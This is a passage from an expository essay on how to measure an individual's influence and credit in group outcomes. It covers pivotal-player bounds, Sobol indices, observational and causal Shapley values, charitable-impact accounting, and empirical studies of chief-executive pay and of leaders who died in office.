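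If the sum is above 1, the actions aren't independent, but the sum doesn't show why they are related. It is also 100 if ninety-nine committee members copy a leader who votes first, although the leader's vote does determine the result. The test shows only that we can't treat all hundred differences as separate contributions.

A sum below 1 is much weaker evidence. With a single shouter in the referee's game, the sum is exactly 1 and the test detects no problem. In the good-year example, the squared correlation between effort and the result is only 0.78, even though the year produces 4.8 of the observed difference of 6.8. The test is most useful in large groups. If a hundred people have equal observed differences on the scale from 0 to 1 and each acts one way half the time, a difference above 0.1 is too large for their actions to be independent. With ten thousand people, the limit is 0.01.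 All these figures assume that the true probabilities are known. If they were instead estimated from only 50 records, the squared correlations of a hundred independent players would sum to about 2 by chance alone.

The test can miss a shared variable even when that variable completely determines the result. *The Player's Effect* (Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues, 2008) constructs voting patterns in which no single vote helps predict the result, although the rule is monotone. The smallest case has seven voters. We can think of them as a board with seven working groups of three, where any two members share exactly one group. A bill passes if every member of at least one group supports it.

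Suppose a hidden coin decides between two kinds of bill. If it lands heads, everyone votes yes with probability 1/8, and otherwise a group picked at random votes yes and the other four members vote no. If it lands tails, everyone votes no with probability 1/8, and otherwise a group picked at random votes no and the other four members vote yes. Every bill of the first kind passes and every bill of the second kind fails. But each member votes yes half the time on both kinds, so all seven observed differences are 0.

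The members still decide the result. When one group votes one way and everyone else votes the other way, any member of the group could reverse the result by switching. Each member is pivotal on 3/8 of bills, as Beth is. Because of how the coin and the rule connect the votes, a forecaster must see several votes together to predict the result. Gradwohl and colleagues show that in larger groups a similar construction can also make every pivotal probability zero.

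### How many people can matter at once

If squared observed differences sum to at most 1, fewer than 1/α² people can each have an observed difference above α. For α = 0.1, that is fewer than 100 people, regardless of the group's size. This limit holds for any voting rule or reward scheme as long as the actions are independent and fair.

Game theorists had a similar result well before IMPACT. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000), in *Pivotal players and the characterization of influence*, define a player's influence as the largest difference that the player's action can make to the expected value of a collective outcome. They call a player whose influence exceeds α "α-pivotal". Their "pivotal" refers to a change in an average, whereas ours refers to the reversal of a particular result. They find the best possible limits on the number of α-pivotal players and on average influence that hold for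 every rule that turns actions into an outcome. An earlier version, *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (1996), emphasises that the limit on the number of players doesn't depend on the size of the group.

They also show that simple majority rule has the largest possible number of these players, a result they call surprising. To see why, suppose each player votes heads or tails independently and with equal probability, and count heads as +1 and tails as −1. The sum of the observed differences is then twice the average product of the outcome and the vote total. For an outcome between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the outcome is 1 whenever the total is positive and 0 whenever it is negative, which is majority rule. With 63 voters, each observed difference is just over 0.1, and with 65 it is just under. The true maximum for α = 0.1 is therefore 63, below the 100 that the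 variance calculation allows.

Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky apply their limits to public goods such as a park or a lighthouse. Each person compares the private cost of contributing with how much their contribution affects the group's chance of getting the good. If contributing costs a tenth of what the good is worth to each person, a person gains by contributing only if doing so raises that chance by more than ten percentage points. The number of such people stays below a fixed limit as the population grows, so the fraction with a selfish reason to contribute shrinks.

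This conclusion requires some randomness in what each person does. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example in which N people repeatedly decide whether to cooperate, and after each round everyone learns only whether anybody defected. If nobody makes a mistake, a single defection always changes this signal, however large N is. The variance bound still holds, because people who always cooperate have no variance in their actions.

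Now suppose each person who means to cooperate accidentally defects with probability 0.01, independently of everyone else. One person's deliberate defection changes the signal only if all the others cooperate. With 100 people this happens in 37% of rounds, but with 1,000 it happens in about one round in 23,000, so the signal no longer gives anyone much reason to cooperate.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, if the players' patience stays the same, a more informative signal can overcome this only if the information grows in proportion to the number of people. Their limit on average influence uses how much the signal reveals about individual behaviour, which improves on earlier limits based on the number of possible signals. The result fits how some large groups operate. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers, which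 monitors its members' individual sales and punishes rule-breakers instead of watching the total supply and punishing everyone.

### When actions are only partly independent

Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky assume that the players' private information is independent, at least once we know some outside event. Gradwohl and colleagues weaken this to pairwise independence: any two players act independently, but three or more together may not. For example, suppose Ann and Beth flip fair coins, and Carol sets hers to heads exactly when theirs differ. Neither Ann's coin nor Beth's alone helps predict Carol's, but the two together determine it.

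Their theorem allows players to have any finite number of actions. It uses two thresholds. A player is (p, α)-pivotal if, with probability greater than p, learning the player's action moves the expected outcome by more than α from its overall average. So α is the size of the shift and p is how often a shift of that size occurs. If the actions are pairwise independent and the outcome lies between −1 and 1, fewer than

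8/(pα²)

players are (p, α)-pivotal.

The theorem's outcome scale is twice as wide as the 0 to 1 scale we have used so far, so every shift is twice as large on it. On our scale, the theorem gives a limit of 2/(pα²). Gradwohl and colleagues also prove that when players make fair and fully independent choices between two actions, fewer than 4/α² players have an observed difference above α. On our scale, this becomes 1/α², the same limit that IMPACT gives.

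The threshold p allows for people who seldom take part. Gradwohl and colleagues borrow an example from Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky in which each of n people votes with probability p and otherwise abstains, and the majority of those who vote decides. About pn people vote each time, and each of them shifts the expected result by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√(pn). If 10,000 people each vote 1% of the time, each vote cast matters about as much as it would among 100 voters. All 10,000 can therefore have substantial influence, but each only rarely. The example also shows that no theorem could replace 1/(pα²) with something that grows more slowly, although the factor of 8 can be smaller.

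Becker (2012), in *A note on the number of α-pivotal players*, strengthens the result by dividing up the variance, a method Becker traces to an appendix of a 1990 paper by Mailath and Postlewaite. The idea behind midco's bound was thus already in print, though not in the form of a measure for Bayesian networks. The calculation is short. Let gᵢ be the shift in the expected outcome on learning player i's action. Pairwise independence makes these shifts uncorrelated with one another, and the covariance of gᵢ with R equals the variance of gᵢ. Subtracting all the shifts from R therefore leaves a remainder with variance

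Var(R) − Σ Var(gᵢ).

A variance can't be negative, so the variances of the shifts sum to at most Var(R). If a player's shift exceeds α with probability greater than p, the shift's variance is greater than pα². An outcome between −1 and 1 has a variance of at most 1, so there are fewer than 1/(pα²) such players, an eighth of the original limit.

Ann, Beth and Carol together account for all of Var(R) if the majority of their three coins decides the outcome. Heads has the majority in three of the four possible combinations, so the variance of R is 3/16. Heads always wins when a given player has heads, and wins half the time when that player has tails. Each player's observed difference is therefore 1/2, and the squares sum to 3/4, which is four times the variance. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that a formula of this kind holds whenever n fair, pairwise independent actions have only n + 1 possible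 combinations, the fewest possible. Their paper gives the sum as a quarter of the variance, which appears to be a slip, since the sum in the three-player example is four times the variance. With the correct factor, if the outcome is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, at least one player must have an observed difference of 1/√n or more.

The limit extends from individuals to small groups of up to m people if any 2m people act independently. Gradwohl and colleagues treat separate small groups as single players, and conclude that removing at most 8m/(pα²) people is enough to leave no (p, α)-pivotal group of m or fewer. A large population can therefore contain a limited number of people who matter, alone or in small groups, while small groups drawn from the rest have little influence on the average outcome.

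Gradwohl and colleagues point out that all these limits fail when everyone acts alike. Suppose a hundred players shout the referee's result, and the payoff is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Knowing any one player's shout then moves the expected payoff from 0 to 1 or −1. With p = α = 0.9, the theorem for pairwise independent actions would allow at most ten players to have shifts that large, but all hundred do. The theorem doesn't apply here because any two shouts always match, so they aren't independent.

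When people react to the same news, it is often more realistic to assume independence only once we know an outside event ω, as Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky do. We can then apply the limit separately for each value of ω. For example, in the version of the referee's game where players sometimes mishear the coin, no shout changes the expected payoff once we know how the coin landed.

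## Crediting players whose actions matter only in combination

IMPACT assigns none of the variance in the parity game, even though every player can reverse the result in every round. To credit the players, we need a measure based on their coins in combination.

### What a player adds alone and in combination

Engineers face the same problem when they run computer models with many uncertain inputs. They often describe each input by two numbers named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index is the fraction of the outcome's variance that we can predict from one input alone:

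first-order index = Var(E(R | a)) / Var(R).

The total index is the fraction that we still can't predict when we know every input except that one:

total index = E(Var(R | all the other inputs)) / Var(R).

If the inputs are independent, the total index covers what an input does alone and everything it does in combination with others. The difference between the total index and the first-order index is the part that arises only in combination, which statisticians call interaction. In the parity game, each player has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. When the outcome is the number of heads, both indices are 1/n because the coins' contributions add up.

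When votes are fair and independent and the result is equally likely to go either way, a voter's first-order index is the square of her observed difference, and her total index is her pivotal probability. In Beth's committee, her first-order index is 9/64, or about 0.14, and her total index is 3/8. The other four members split evenly with probability 3/8, in which case the result depends on Beth's coin and has a variance of 1/4. Otherwise, their votes have already settled the result, and no variance remains. The average remaining variance is therefore 3/8 × 1/4, which is 3/8 of the result's overall variance.

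Neither index divides the outcome among the players. Cho and Joseph (2026) explain in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that with independent inputs, the first-order indices sum to at most 1 and the total indices to at least 1. For example, an interaction among three inputs is counted in none of the first-order indices and in all three total indices. The first-order and total sums are 0.70 and 1.88 in Beth's committee, and 0 and n in the parity game.

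### Averaging over the orders of joining

The Shapley value solves this problem by adding players to a group one at a time. Each player's credit is the increase in the group's worth when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders. Here, a group's worth is the variance of the forecast of R made by someone who knows what all its members did, Var(E(R | the group's actions)).

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) lists four properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value. The players' shares sum to the worth of the whole group. Two players who always add the same amount get the same share, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. When two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

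In the parity game, the players' actions together determine the result, but knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict it. The last player to join therefore adds the entire variance of 1/4. Each of the n players joins last in 1/n of the possible orders, so each gets 1/(4n). When inputs are independent, the Shapley value always splits an interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the example where effort added 3 in good years and 1 in bad ones, IMPACT left 0.25 unassigned. The Shapley value splits this equally between the year and the worker, whose shares become 12.375 and 1.125.

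Stavrianos, who devised IMPACT under the name midco, later wrote in a comment, "I now suspect that the Impact is analogous to Shapley Value". He expected that a version of his post based on Shapley values would reach similar results. At least when we divide the variance, the results differ in his own parity game, where IMPACT gives each player 0 and the Shapley value gives each player 1/(4n). The two measures agree in the game of counting heads, where the players are independent and their contributions add. He also wondered whether his bound on the sum of the shares would hold for Shapley values. It does, because Shapley shares of the variance sum to exactly the variance.

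### Settling the result in a roll call

Specialists in voting usually divide credit for the decision itself, using the Shapley–Shubik index. *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (Kurz, 2016) describes the index with a roll call in which voters answer in random order, and the credit goes to the voter whose answer first leaves only one possible result. In the parity game this is always the last player called. Each of the n players is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/n of the credit.

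The usual formula for the index gives a different answer for parity. It defines a group's worth as the result when its members vote yes and everyone else votes no. With three players, each gets 1/3, but with two, each gets 0 because the gain from the first yes cancels the loss from the second. Kurz notes that the formula can fail to distribute the full credit when an extra yes can defeat a proposal. His own definition avoids this by counting how many results remain possible after each vote.

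The index gives another way to handle Machover's example, in which five voters are never pivotal because close votes never happen. Kurz proves that, under a monotone voting rule, correlation between votes doesn't change a voter's chance of settling the roll call, provided the probability of each combination of votes depends only on its number of yes votes. Machover's example meets this condition, as do voters who always vote alike. Each of the five voters therefore gets 1/5, and a bystander without a vote gets 0, whatever opinion he announces. But the index, like the Penrose–Banzhaf index, describes the voting rule and doesn't measure how often the voters' actions make a difference in practice.

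### When shouters share the credit

Dividing variance does take account of how people behave, but it brings back the problem of the referee's coin. Suppose we divide the variance of the payoff among the coin and n shouters. Any one of these n + 1 variables predicts the payoff perfectly, so whichever joins first gets all of the 1/4 and the others add nothing. Each therefore gets

1/(4(n + 1)).

With a hundred shouters, the coin alone determines the payoff but receives 1/101 of the credit, and the shouters, who have no effect on the payoff, receive the rest. The Shapley value prevents double counting, since the shares sum to the right total, but it still gives credit for correlation.

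Owen and Prieur accept this kind of result. They prove that two inputs get equal shares whenever each determines the other. In one of their examples, the output is the second input plus a million times the first, and the first input is a million times the second. They find equal shares "quite reasonable" because either input alone determines the output. This is a good argument about prediction, but it gives no reason to think that changing one input would have the same effect as changing the other.

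The correlation doesn't have to be perfect for a player with no effect to get credit. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) considers two normally distributed inputs with correlation ρ, where the output equals the first input. The second input predicts a fraction ρ² of the variance if it joins first and adds nothing if it joins second, so it gets the average, ρ²/2. With a correlation of 0.9, it receives 40% of the credit for an output that doesn't depend on it. If Ann is the only shouter and mishears the coin 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.8 and her share is 32%.

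Iooss and Prieur suggest that the Sobol indices can reveal such cases. The second input in their example has a first-order index of ρ² and a total index of 0, which they interpret as importance due only to correlation. Ann's shout fits this pattern, with a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 0. But the obedient messenger's message fits it too, even though the message determines the payoff. A total index of 0 shows only that the other variables make this one redundant for prediction. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) also points out that the indices can't be read as percentages of explained variance when the inputs are dependent.

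We can calculate the predictive version even when some combinations of actions never occur. Owen and Prieur imagine predicting a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs. No male turtle carries eggs, so we can't compare egg-bearing males with other males. The Shapley value still divides the variance in weight between the two facts, because it depends only on how well the existing records predict the outcome.

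Cho and Joseph call credit for inactive inputs "a serious issue" and build on a remedy by Herin and colleagues called proportional marginal effects. Like the Shapley value, this method averages over the orders in which inputs can join a group, but it measures a group's worth by its total index and gives more weight to orders in which the groups formed along the way are worth little. In Cho and Joseph's example, the output is the sum of two independent inputs plus a thousandth of a third, which has a 0.9 correlation with the first. The Shapley value gives the third input 20% of the credit, while proportional marginal effects give it about one two-millionth.

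If Ann sometimes mishears, this method gives all the credit to the coin and none to her, as we would want. But if a messenger sometimes makes mistakes, it gives him all the credit and the coin none, although the coin supplies most of the variation in his messages. This happens because the method finds the variables that still help to predict the outcome when we know all the others, so it favours the last variable in a causal chain. The variables must also sometimes disagree. If Ann always shouts what the coin shows, we can't distinguish the two in the data, and they again share the credit equally.

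### Setting the actions from outside

To exclude correlation from a group's worth, we can set its members' actions from outside rather than observe them. We draw the values as they normally occur and measure how much the expected outcome varies. Setting any number of shouts leaves the chance of winning at 1/2, so a group of only shouters is worth 0. A group that includes the coin is worth 1/4. The coin therefore gets 1/4 and every shouter gets 0.

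Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for this approach using what amounts to the referee's game with one shouter. They consider an algorithm that uses only the first of its two inputs, and data in which the two inputs are always equal. They divide the gap between one particular output and the average output, rather than the variance. If the output is 1 and the average is 1/2, the observational version credits the unused input with 1/4, while the interventional version credits it with 0. They were criticizing the theory behind SHAP, a popular program for explaining predictions. The theory defined the values by conditioning, but the program approximated them by a method equivalent to intervention. They recommended keeping the approximation and changing the theory.

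Their version assumes that no input influences another. That is reasonable for the inputs of an algorithm, which an analyst can set independently, but not for a coin and a messenger. If we set the coin without letting the message follow it, the payoff doesn't change, so this version gives the messenger all the credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead lets the effects of an intervention spread through the causal diagram and separates each variable's contribution into a direct and an indirect part. Setting either the coin or the message now determines the payoff, so each gets 1/8, and the coin's share is entirely indirect.

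The good-year example shows how much the choice matters when effort and the year are only partly correlated. Suppose the year was good, the worker made the effort and the result was 8. The average result is 4, so there are 4 points to divide. As before, the expected result is 7.8 given a good year and 7.4 given effort, but only 5 if we make the worker try.

In the observational version, effort adds 3.4 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, an average of 1.8. With an intervention that spreads through the diagram, it adds 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, an average of 0.6. The table also includes the version that treats the inputs as unconnected, and Frye, Rowat and Feige's asymmetric Shapley values, which allow only orders in which causes join before their effects.

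| Version of the Shapley value | Credit to the year | Credit to effort |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Interventional, inputs treated as unconnected | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Interventional, effects spread through the diagram | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Asymmetric, causes always join first | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The observational figure for effort is too high because it includes credit for good years. The other three figures differ in how they assign credit for effort that the good year prompted. The version that treats the inputs as unconnected gives that credit to the worker. The asymmetric version gives it to the year, and its figure of 0.2 is also the IMPACT of making the effort in a good year. The remaining version splits the credit between the worker and the year.

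The asymmetric version drops the requirement that variables carrying the same information be treated equally. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this symmetry property controversial because it can obscure known causal relationships. Symmetry does obscure them in the referee's game when we use the observational version.

Luck can also have its own share. Suppose random noise had raised the result from 8 to 8.7. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) proves that noise receives the outcome minus its expected value given its causes, if the noise adds to the outcome and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and those causes. Here the noise receives 0.7, and the interventional shares of the year and the worker stay at 3.4 and 0.6.

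### Crediting only what each variable adds

The interventional version gives the obedient messenger half the credit, although he only passes on the coin's result. The split also depends on how many messengers we count. If we describe the same chain in more detail, as five obedient messengers passing on the result one after another, the coin's share falls from 1/8 to 1/24, and each message also gets 1/24.

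Intrinsic causal contributions, which Janzing and colleagues illustrated with delayed trains, don't have this problem. Janzing and colleagues write each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term, which represents what the variable itself adds. They then express the outcome in terms of the noise alone and use the Shapley value to divide the outcome's variance among the noise terms. An exact copy has no noise, so it gets 0. They prove that inserting copies into a chain leaves every other contribution unchanged, so the coin keeps its 1/4 however many obedient messengers there are.

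For a messenger who misreports the coin 10% of the time, the noise is whether he makes a mistake. Knowing only this doesn't help us predict the payoff, because the coin is fair. Once we know how the coin landed, the noise accounts for the remaining variance of 0.09. The messenger's intrinsic contribution is the average of 0 and 0.09, which is 0.045, and the coin's is 0.205. IMPACT assigns the messenger the whole 0.09 because the coin always comes first in its calculation. Janzing and colleagues think such a fixed order is reasonable when there is only one possible causal order, as in a process that unfolds over time, and otherwise prefer the average.

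They also describe three authors who take turns writing a document, each adding a section and passing the document on. Each author's intrinsic contribution is the section he or she wrote. But the last author could have altered all three sections and the first author only one, so the last author has the most influence in the interventional sense. If the first section contains an error, we might blame the last author for not correcting it, provided that correcting other people's sections was part of the job.

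A disadvantage of intrinsic contributions is that they can depend on facts that neither records nor experiments reveal. Suppose that in the two-player parity game nobody ever sees the other player's coin. Ann wins half the time whether her coin shows heads or tails, and still does if we set her coin ourselves. The same would be true if the payoff depended only on the hidden coin. But her intrinsic contribution is 1/8 in the parity game and 0 in the other.

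Janzing and colleagues defend this dependence with an example from cryptography. A computer can encrypt a text by combining it with a random key under the parity rule. Without the key, the encrypted text shows no statistical relation to the original. Yet the original contributed to the encrypted text, since anyone with the key could recover it. The defence is convincing when somebody could in principle find the key. It also means we must know how the outcome came about before we can calculate the contribution.

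Saarela and Karvanen define their ordered shares directly from observed variables, so they don't have to specify the noise. They caution that these shares may differ from intrinsic contributions, and that causal credit in general can depend on how detailed the diagram is.

### The measures compared

The table gives each measure for one player in the four games. In the last two columns, the coin also shares the credit. Sobol indices are fractions of the variance, while IMPACT and the Shapley measures are amounts of variance. The total variance is n/4 in the counting heads game and 1/4 in the others. The interventional Shapley value lets effects spread through the diagram.

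| Measure | Counting heads, n players | Parity, n players (two or more) | Referee's coin, n shouters | Obedient messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pivotal probability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Variance of IMPACT | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order Sobol index | 1/n | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 1/n | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Observational Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/(4n) | 1/(4(n + 1)) | 1/8 |
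| Interventional Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/(4n) | 0 | 1/8 |
| Intrinsic causal contribution | 1/4 | 1/(4n) | 0 | 0 |

Only the pivotal probability and the interventional Shapley value are positive in exactly the three games where changing the player's action would change the payoff. The pivotal probability doesn't divide credit among the players, since they can all have a value of 1 at once. The interventional Shapley value does divide credit, but a player's share may be small only because many people had to act together or pass on the same message. In a parity game with a thousand players, for example, each player gets a thousandth of the credit but can still reverse every result by changing their action.

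Intrinsic contributions are better for tracing variation to its source. Like IMPACT, they show that the obedient messenger adds no variation, but they also credit the parity players, which IMPACT does not.

Forecasters should still use an observational measure. *cc-Shapley* (2026) includes an example in which neither of two features influences the target, so interventional Shapley values and intrinsic contributions are zero for both. Zero is the right score for assigning credit, but a doctor diagnosing a disease relies on symptoms, which would also score zero because they are effects of the disease.

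### Credit for charitable work

Donors and charities face the same choice between measures when several of them contribute to one result. They often use the simple counterfactual, which is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without a given person or organisation. In his essay *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere argues that they should use the Shapley value instead. He defines a group's value as what it would achieve without the others. This makes his version interventional, so someone who merely announces other people's successes gets no credit.

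One of his examples, which he credits to Rohin Shah, has two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If they choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because it would have failed without either of them. These impacts sum to 30, twice the benefit produced. Donors who compare 15 with 10 will choose the joint project, although the separate projects would produce 20 in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so donors who compare these values will choose the separate projects.

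Counterfactual impacts can also sum to less than the total impact. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Sempere considers a charity with one vacancy and seven qualified applicants, where filling the post produces 100 units of benefit. No single applicant is necessary, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. He gives the charity a Shapley value of 85.71 and each applicant 2.38, but these are the figures for six applicants. With seven, the charity gets 87.5, because it adds all 100 units unless it joins first, which happens in one-eighth of the possible orders, and each applicant gets about 1.79.

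These examples make a good case for using the Shapley value to divide credit. Sempere also claims that if everyone maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, the total benefit per dollar will be as large as possible. His proof is informal, and the claim is false in general. Suppose a second donor is certain to fund a project worth 10 that needs only one donor. You could use your money to pay for the same project, which would add nothing, or to fund another worth 4. Your Shapley value would be 5 for the first option, as for Newton and Leibniz, and 4 for the second, so maximising it would waste your money. Your counterfactual impact would be 0 for the first option and 4 for the second.

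Shapley values can mislead in the same way in the two-donor example. If the other donor has irreversibly paid into the joint project, completing it would produce 15 in total, while funding a separate project would produce only 10. Your Shapley values for these choices are 7.5 and 10, so they favour the worse one. When other people's actions are fixed, the counterfactual correctly measures what your decision changes. If the donors can still coordinate, they can compare the totals of 15 and 20 and choose the larger without dividing credit. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, when they want to report their achievements without claiming the same benefit twice.

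Sempere also acknowledges that donors comparing charities would be misled if some charities calculated the price of saving a life from counterfactual impact and others from Shapley values. If saving a life requires a $5,000 donation and three other essential participants, the donor's counterfactual impact is one life but the Shapley value is a quarter of a life, so the apparent price rises from $5,000 to $20,000.

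Shapley values also depend on whom we count as a separate participant. In another of his examples, a state government vaccinates 3 million people, and a small organisation sends reminders that lead to another 500,000 vaccinations. If we count the government as one participant, the organisation gets credit for 250,000 of the additional vaccinations. If we instead count ten government agencies as separate participants, all of them essential, its credit falls to about 45,000, even though its reminders had the same effect.

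## Estimating individual impact from records and repeated runs

Sempere's examples state what each group would achieve without a given member. In real organisations we have to estimate this, usually from records that describe the shared variable badly or omit it. Back-door adjustment then leaves some bias, as it did when a newspaper's unreliable verdicts stood in for the true state of trade. To get around this, researchers mainly subtract the outcomes of other people who faced the same events, look for changes of personnel that those events did not cause, or, if the game runs on a computer, replay it with the same luck and one action changed.

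### Subtracting what happened to others

Judging people against others in the same position is called relative performance evaluation. The economist Bengt Holmström gave the standard argument for it, and Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, set out a simple version. Suppose a company's performance is

p = a + δo + u,

where a is the manager's effort, o is an event that shareholders can observe, such as a change in the oil price, δ is how strongly that event affects the company, and u is luck that nobody can observe. Shareholders see p and o but not a, so they link pay to performance to give the manager a reason to work. Linking pay to δo as well gives no further reason, because the manager can't influence o. It does make the manager's income less certain, and a manager who dislikes risk will want higher average pay in return. Under certain technical assumptions,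 the best contract therefore pays for p − δo, which equals a + u.

If nobody can measure the event directly, the results of others who faced it can show how large it was. In the good-year example, a good year adds 6 to a team's result and effort adds 2. Suppose the trade has many similar teams whose workers also try in 90% of good years and 10% of bad ones. The average team then produces 7.8 in a good year and 0.2 in a bad one.

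| Year | Effort | Result | Average of the other teams | Result minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 8 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Good | No | 6 | 7.8 | −1.8 |
| Bad | Yes | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Bad | No | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Effort raises the last column by 2 in either kind of year, so a bonus based on that column would reward the worker correctly for trying. But an analyst who averaged the column separately over the years with effort and the years without would get 0.36 and −0.36, a difference of only 0.72. The other workers also try harder in good years, so the subtraction removes their extra effort along with the boom's effect.

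To avoid this, the analyst can compare, within each year, teams whose worker tried with teams whose worker did not, and then average the differences over the years. This gives 2, even if nobody recorded which years were good, because all the teams compared faced the same year and gained equally from it. If a good year added 6 to one team and only 4 to the others, subtracting the others' results would leave a third of the good year's effect in that team's score. In Holmström's formula, δ corrects for this, but someone has to estimate it.

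### Whether boards pay chief executives for luck

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether company boards filter out luck when they set chief executives' pay. They first predicted each company's performance from a measure of luck, then estimated how much the chief executive's pay rose with the predicted performance. If boards filtered out luck completely, pay would not rise with predicted performance.

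They began with 827 yearly records from large American oil companies between 1977 and 1994, using the price of crude oil as the measure of luck. They then studied 792 large corporations in various industries between 1984 and 1991, measuring luck by exchange rates, which affect how much foreign competition an industry faces, and by the average performance of other companies in the same industry. The table shows the percentage rise in total pay for each extra percentage point of accounting return, or for each 1% rise in shareholder wealth. The standard errors, in brackets, indicate how far chance could have moved the estimates.

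| Measure of luck | Measure of performance | Response of pay to performance in general | Response of pay to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | Accounting return | 0.82 (0.16) | 2.15 (1.04) |
| Oil price | Shareholder wealth | 0.38 (0.03) | 0.35 (0.17) |
| Exchange rates | Accounting return | 2.36 (0.28) | 4.39 (2.17) |
| Exchange rates | Shareholder wealth | 0.31 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.23) |
| Industry average | Accounting return | 2.07 (0.21) | 4.00 (0.86) |
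| Industry average | Shareholder wealth | 0.25 (0.02) | 0.29 (0.19) |

Boards rewarded luck about as much as performance in general, or more. Several of the estimates are imprecise, and the last one alone would not rule out that boards filtered out luck completely. But the pattern is similar for three kinds of luck, and it also appears in salaries and bonuses, which boards can adjust each year. In the oil industry, average pay rose while the oil price fell in five of seventeen years, and pay never fell while the price rose.

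Boards may have good reasons to pay for luck. When oil is expensive, rival companies may offer more for experienced oil executives, so a board has to pay more to keep its own. Boards may also want executives to foresee changes in the oil price and prepare for them. Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that their method picks up the average company's response, so it shows boards rewarding executives who did no better than their rivals. They also found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%. They take this as evidence that some executives influence their own pay when nobody is watching closely. That seems reasonable, since well-run companies face the same rival offers. These results show how boards give credit but don't measure how much any executive contributed.

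### When people affect the comparison group

Subtraction gives the wrong estimate if the person we are judging affects the others. Suppose the worker's effort adds 2 to their own team's output, and there is one other team. If the effort also inspires the other team to produce 1 more, the two teams together gain 3, but the worker gets credit for only 1. If the effort instead takes customers from the other team and reduces its output by 1, the two teams gain only 1, but the worker gets credit for 3. Relative pay would then favour workers who harm other teams over workers who help them.

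In 1993 the economist Charles Manski distinguished several reasons why members of a group behave alike. A correlated effect occurs when they face the same circumstances or have similar characteristics, and an endogenous effect occurs when each person's behaviour responds to the others' behaviour. The referee's coin produces a correlated effect, while a worker who inspires colleagues produces an endogenous one. Manski showed that records of behaviour often can't separate the two. He compared the problem to watching a person and their reflection move together without knowing how mirrors work.

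Records can be unable to distinguish a shared shock from workers' effects on each other's teams. Suppose two teams' results each have a variance of 1.25 and their covariance is 1. One explanation is that both teams faced a shared shock with a variance of 1, and each also had independent luck with a variance of 0.25. Another is that there was no shock, the two workers' efforts were independent and each had a variance of 1, and each team received all of its own worker's effort and half of the other's. If all these quantities follow bell curves, both explanations produce the same distribution of records.

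Subtracting the other team's result removes the effect of a shared shock, as intended. But when there is no shared shock, an extra unit of effort raises the result of the worker's own team by 1 and the other team's by 0.5, so subtraction credits the worker with 0.5 for an action that added 1.5 in total.

Bertrand and Mullainathan considered industry averages the most questionable of their three measures because a company can influence its rivals. They left each company out of its own industry's average, but that doesn't remove this influence. Oil prices and exchange rates are safer because a single executive can hardly move them. For example, the oil price collapsed at the end of 1985 because Saudi Arabia decided to produce more.

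### Leaders who died in office

Subtraction helps little when hardly anyone faced the same events, as with heads of government. Comparing a country's growth under one leader with its growth under the next is also misleading, because growth affects who stays in power. Jones and Olken (2005) cite evidence in *Do Leaders Matter?* that coups are less likely when growth is high, and that American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom.

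Jones and Olken therefore looked for changes of leader that the economy did not cause. They listed the national leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 105 who had died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations because political or economic trouble may have motivated the killers. Of the remaining 77 leaders, who died of natural causes or in accidents, 57 had usable growth data and did not die too soon after another leader in the sample. For each of these 57, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before the death with the average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

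On average, growth fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Leaders may still matter, because growth may rise after a bad leader dies and fall after a good one does, and these changes cancel out in the average. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. Averaging hides the players' influence in the parity game in the same way. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed more than usual around leaders' deaths, in either direction.

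The variance of these changes was 31% higher than ordinary fluctuations in growth would produce, and we can use this to estimate how much leaders differ. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If leaders made no difference and each year were independent, the change from one five-year average to another would have a variance of 2 × 36/5 = 14.4. Replacing the leader adds 31% of this, or about 4.5. The old and new leaders each contribute half, about 2.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The true figure would be higher if successive leaders tend to resemble each other.

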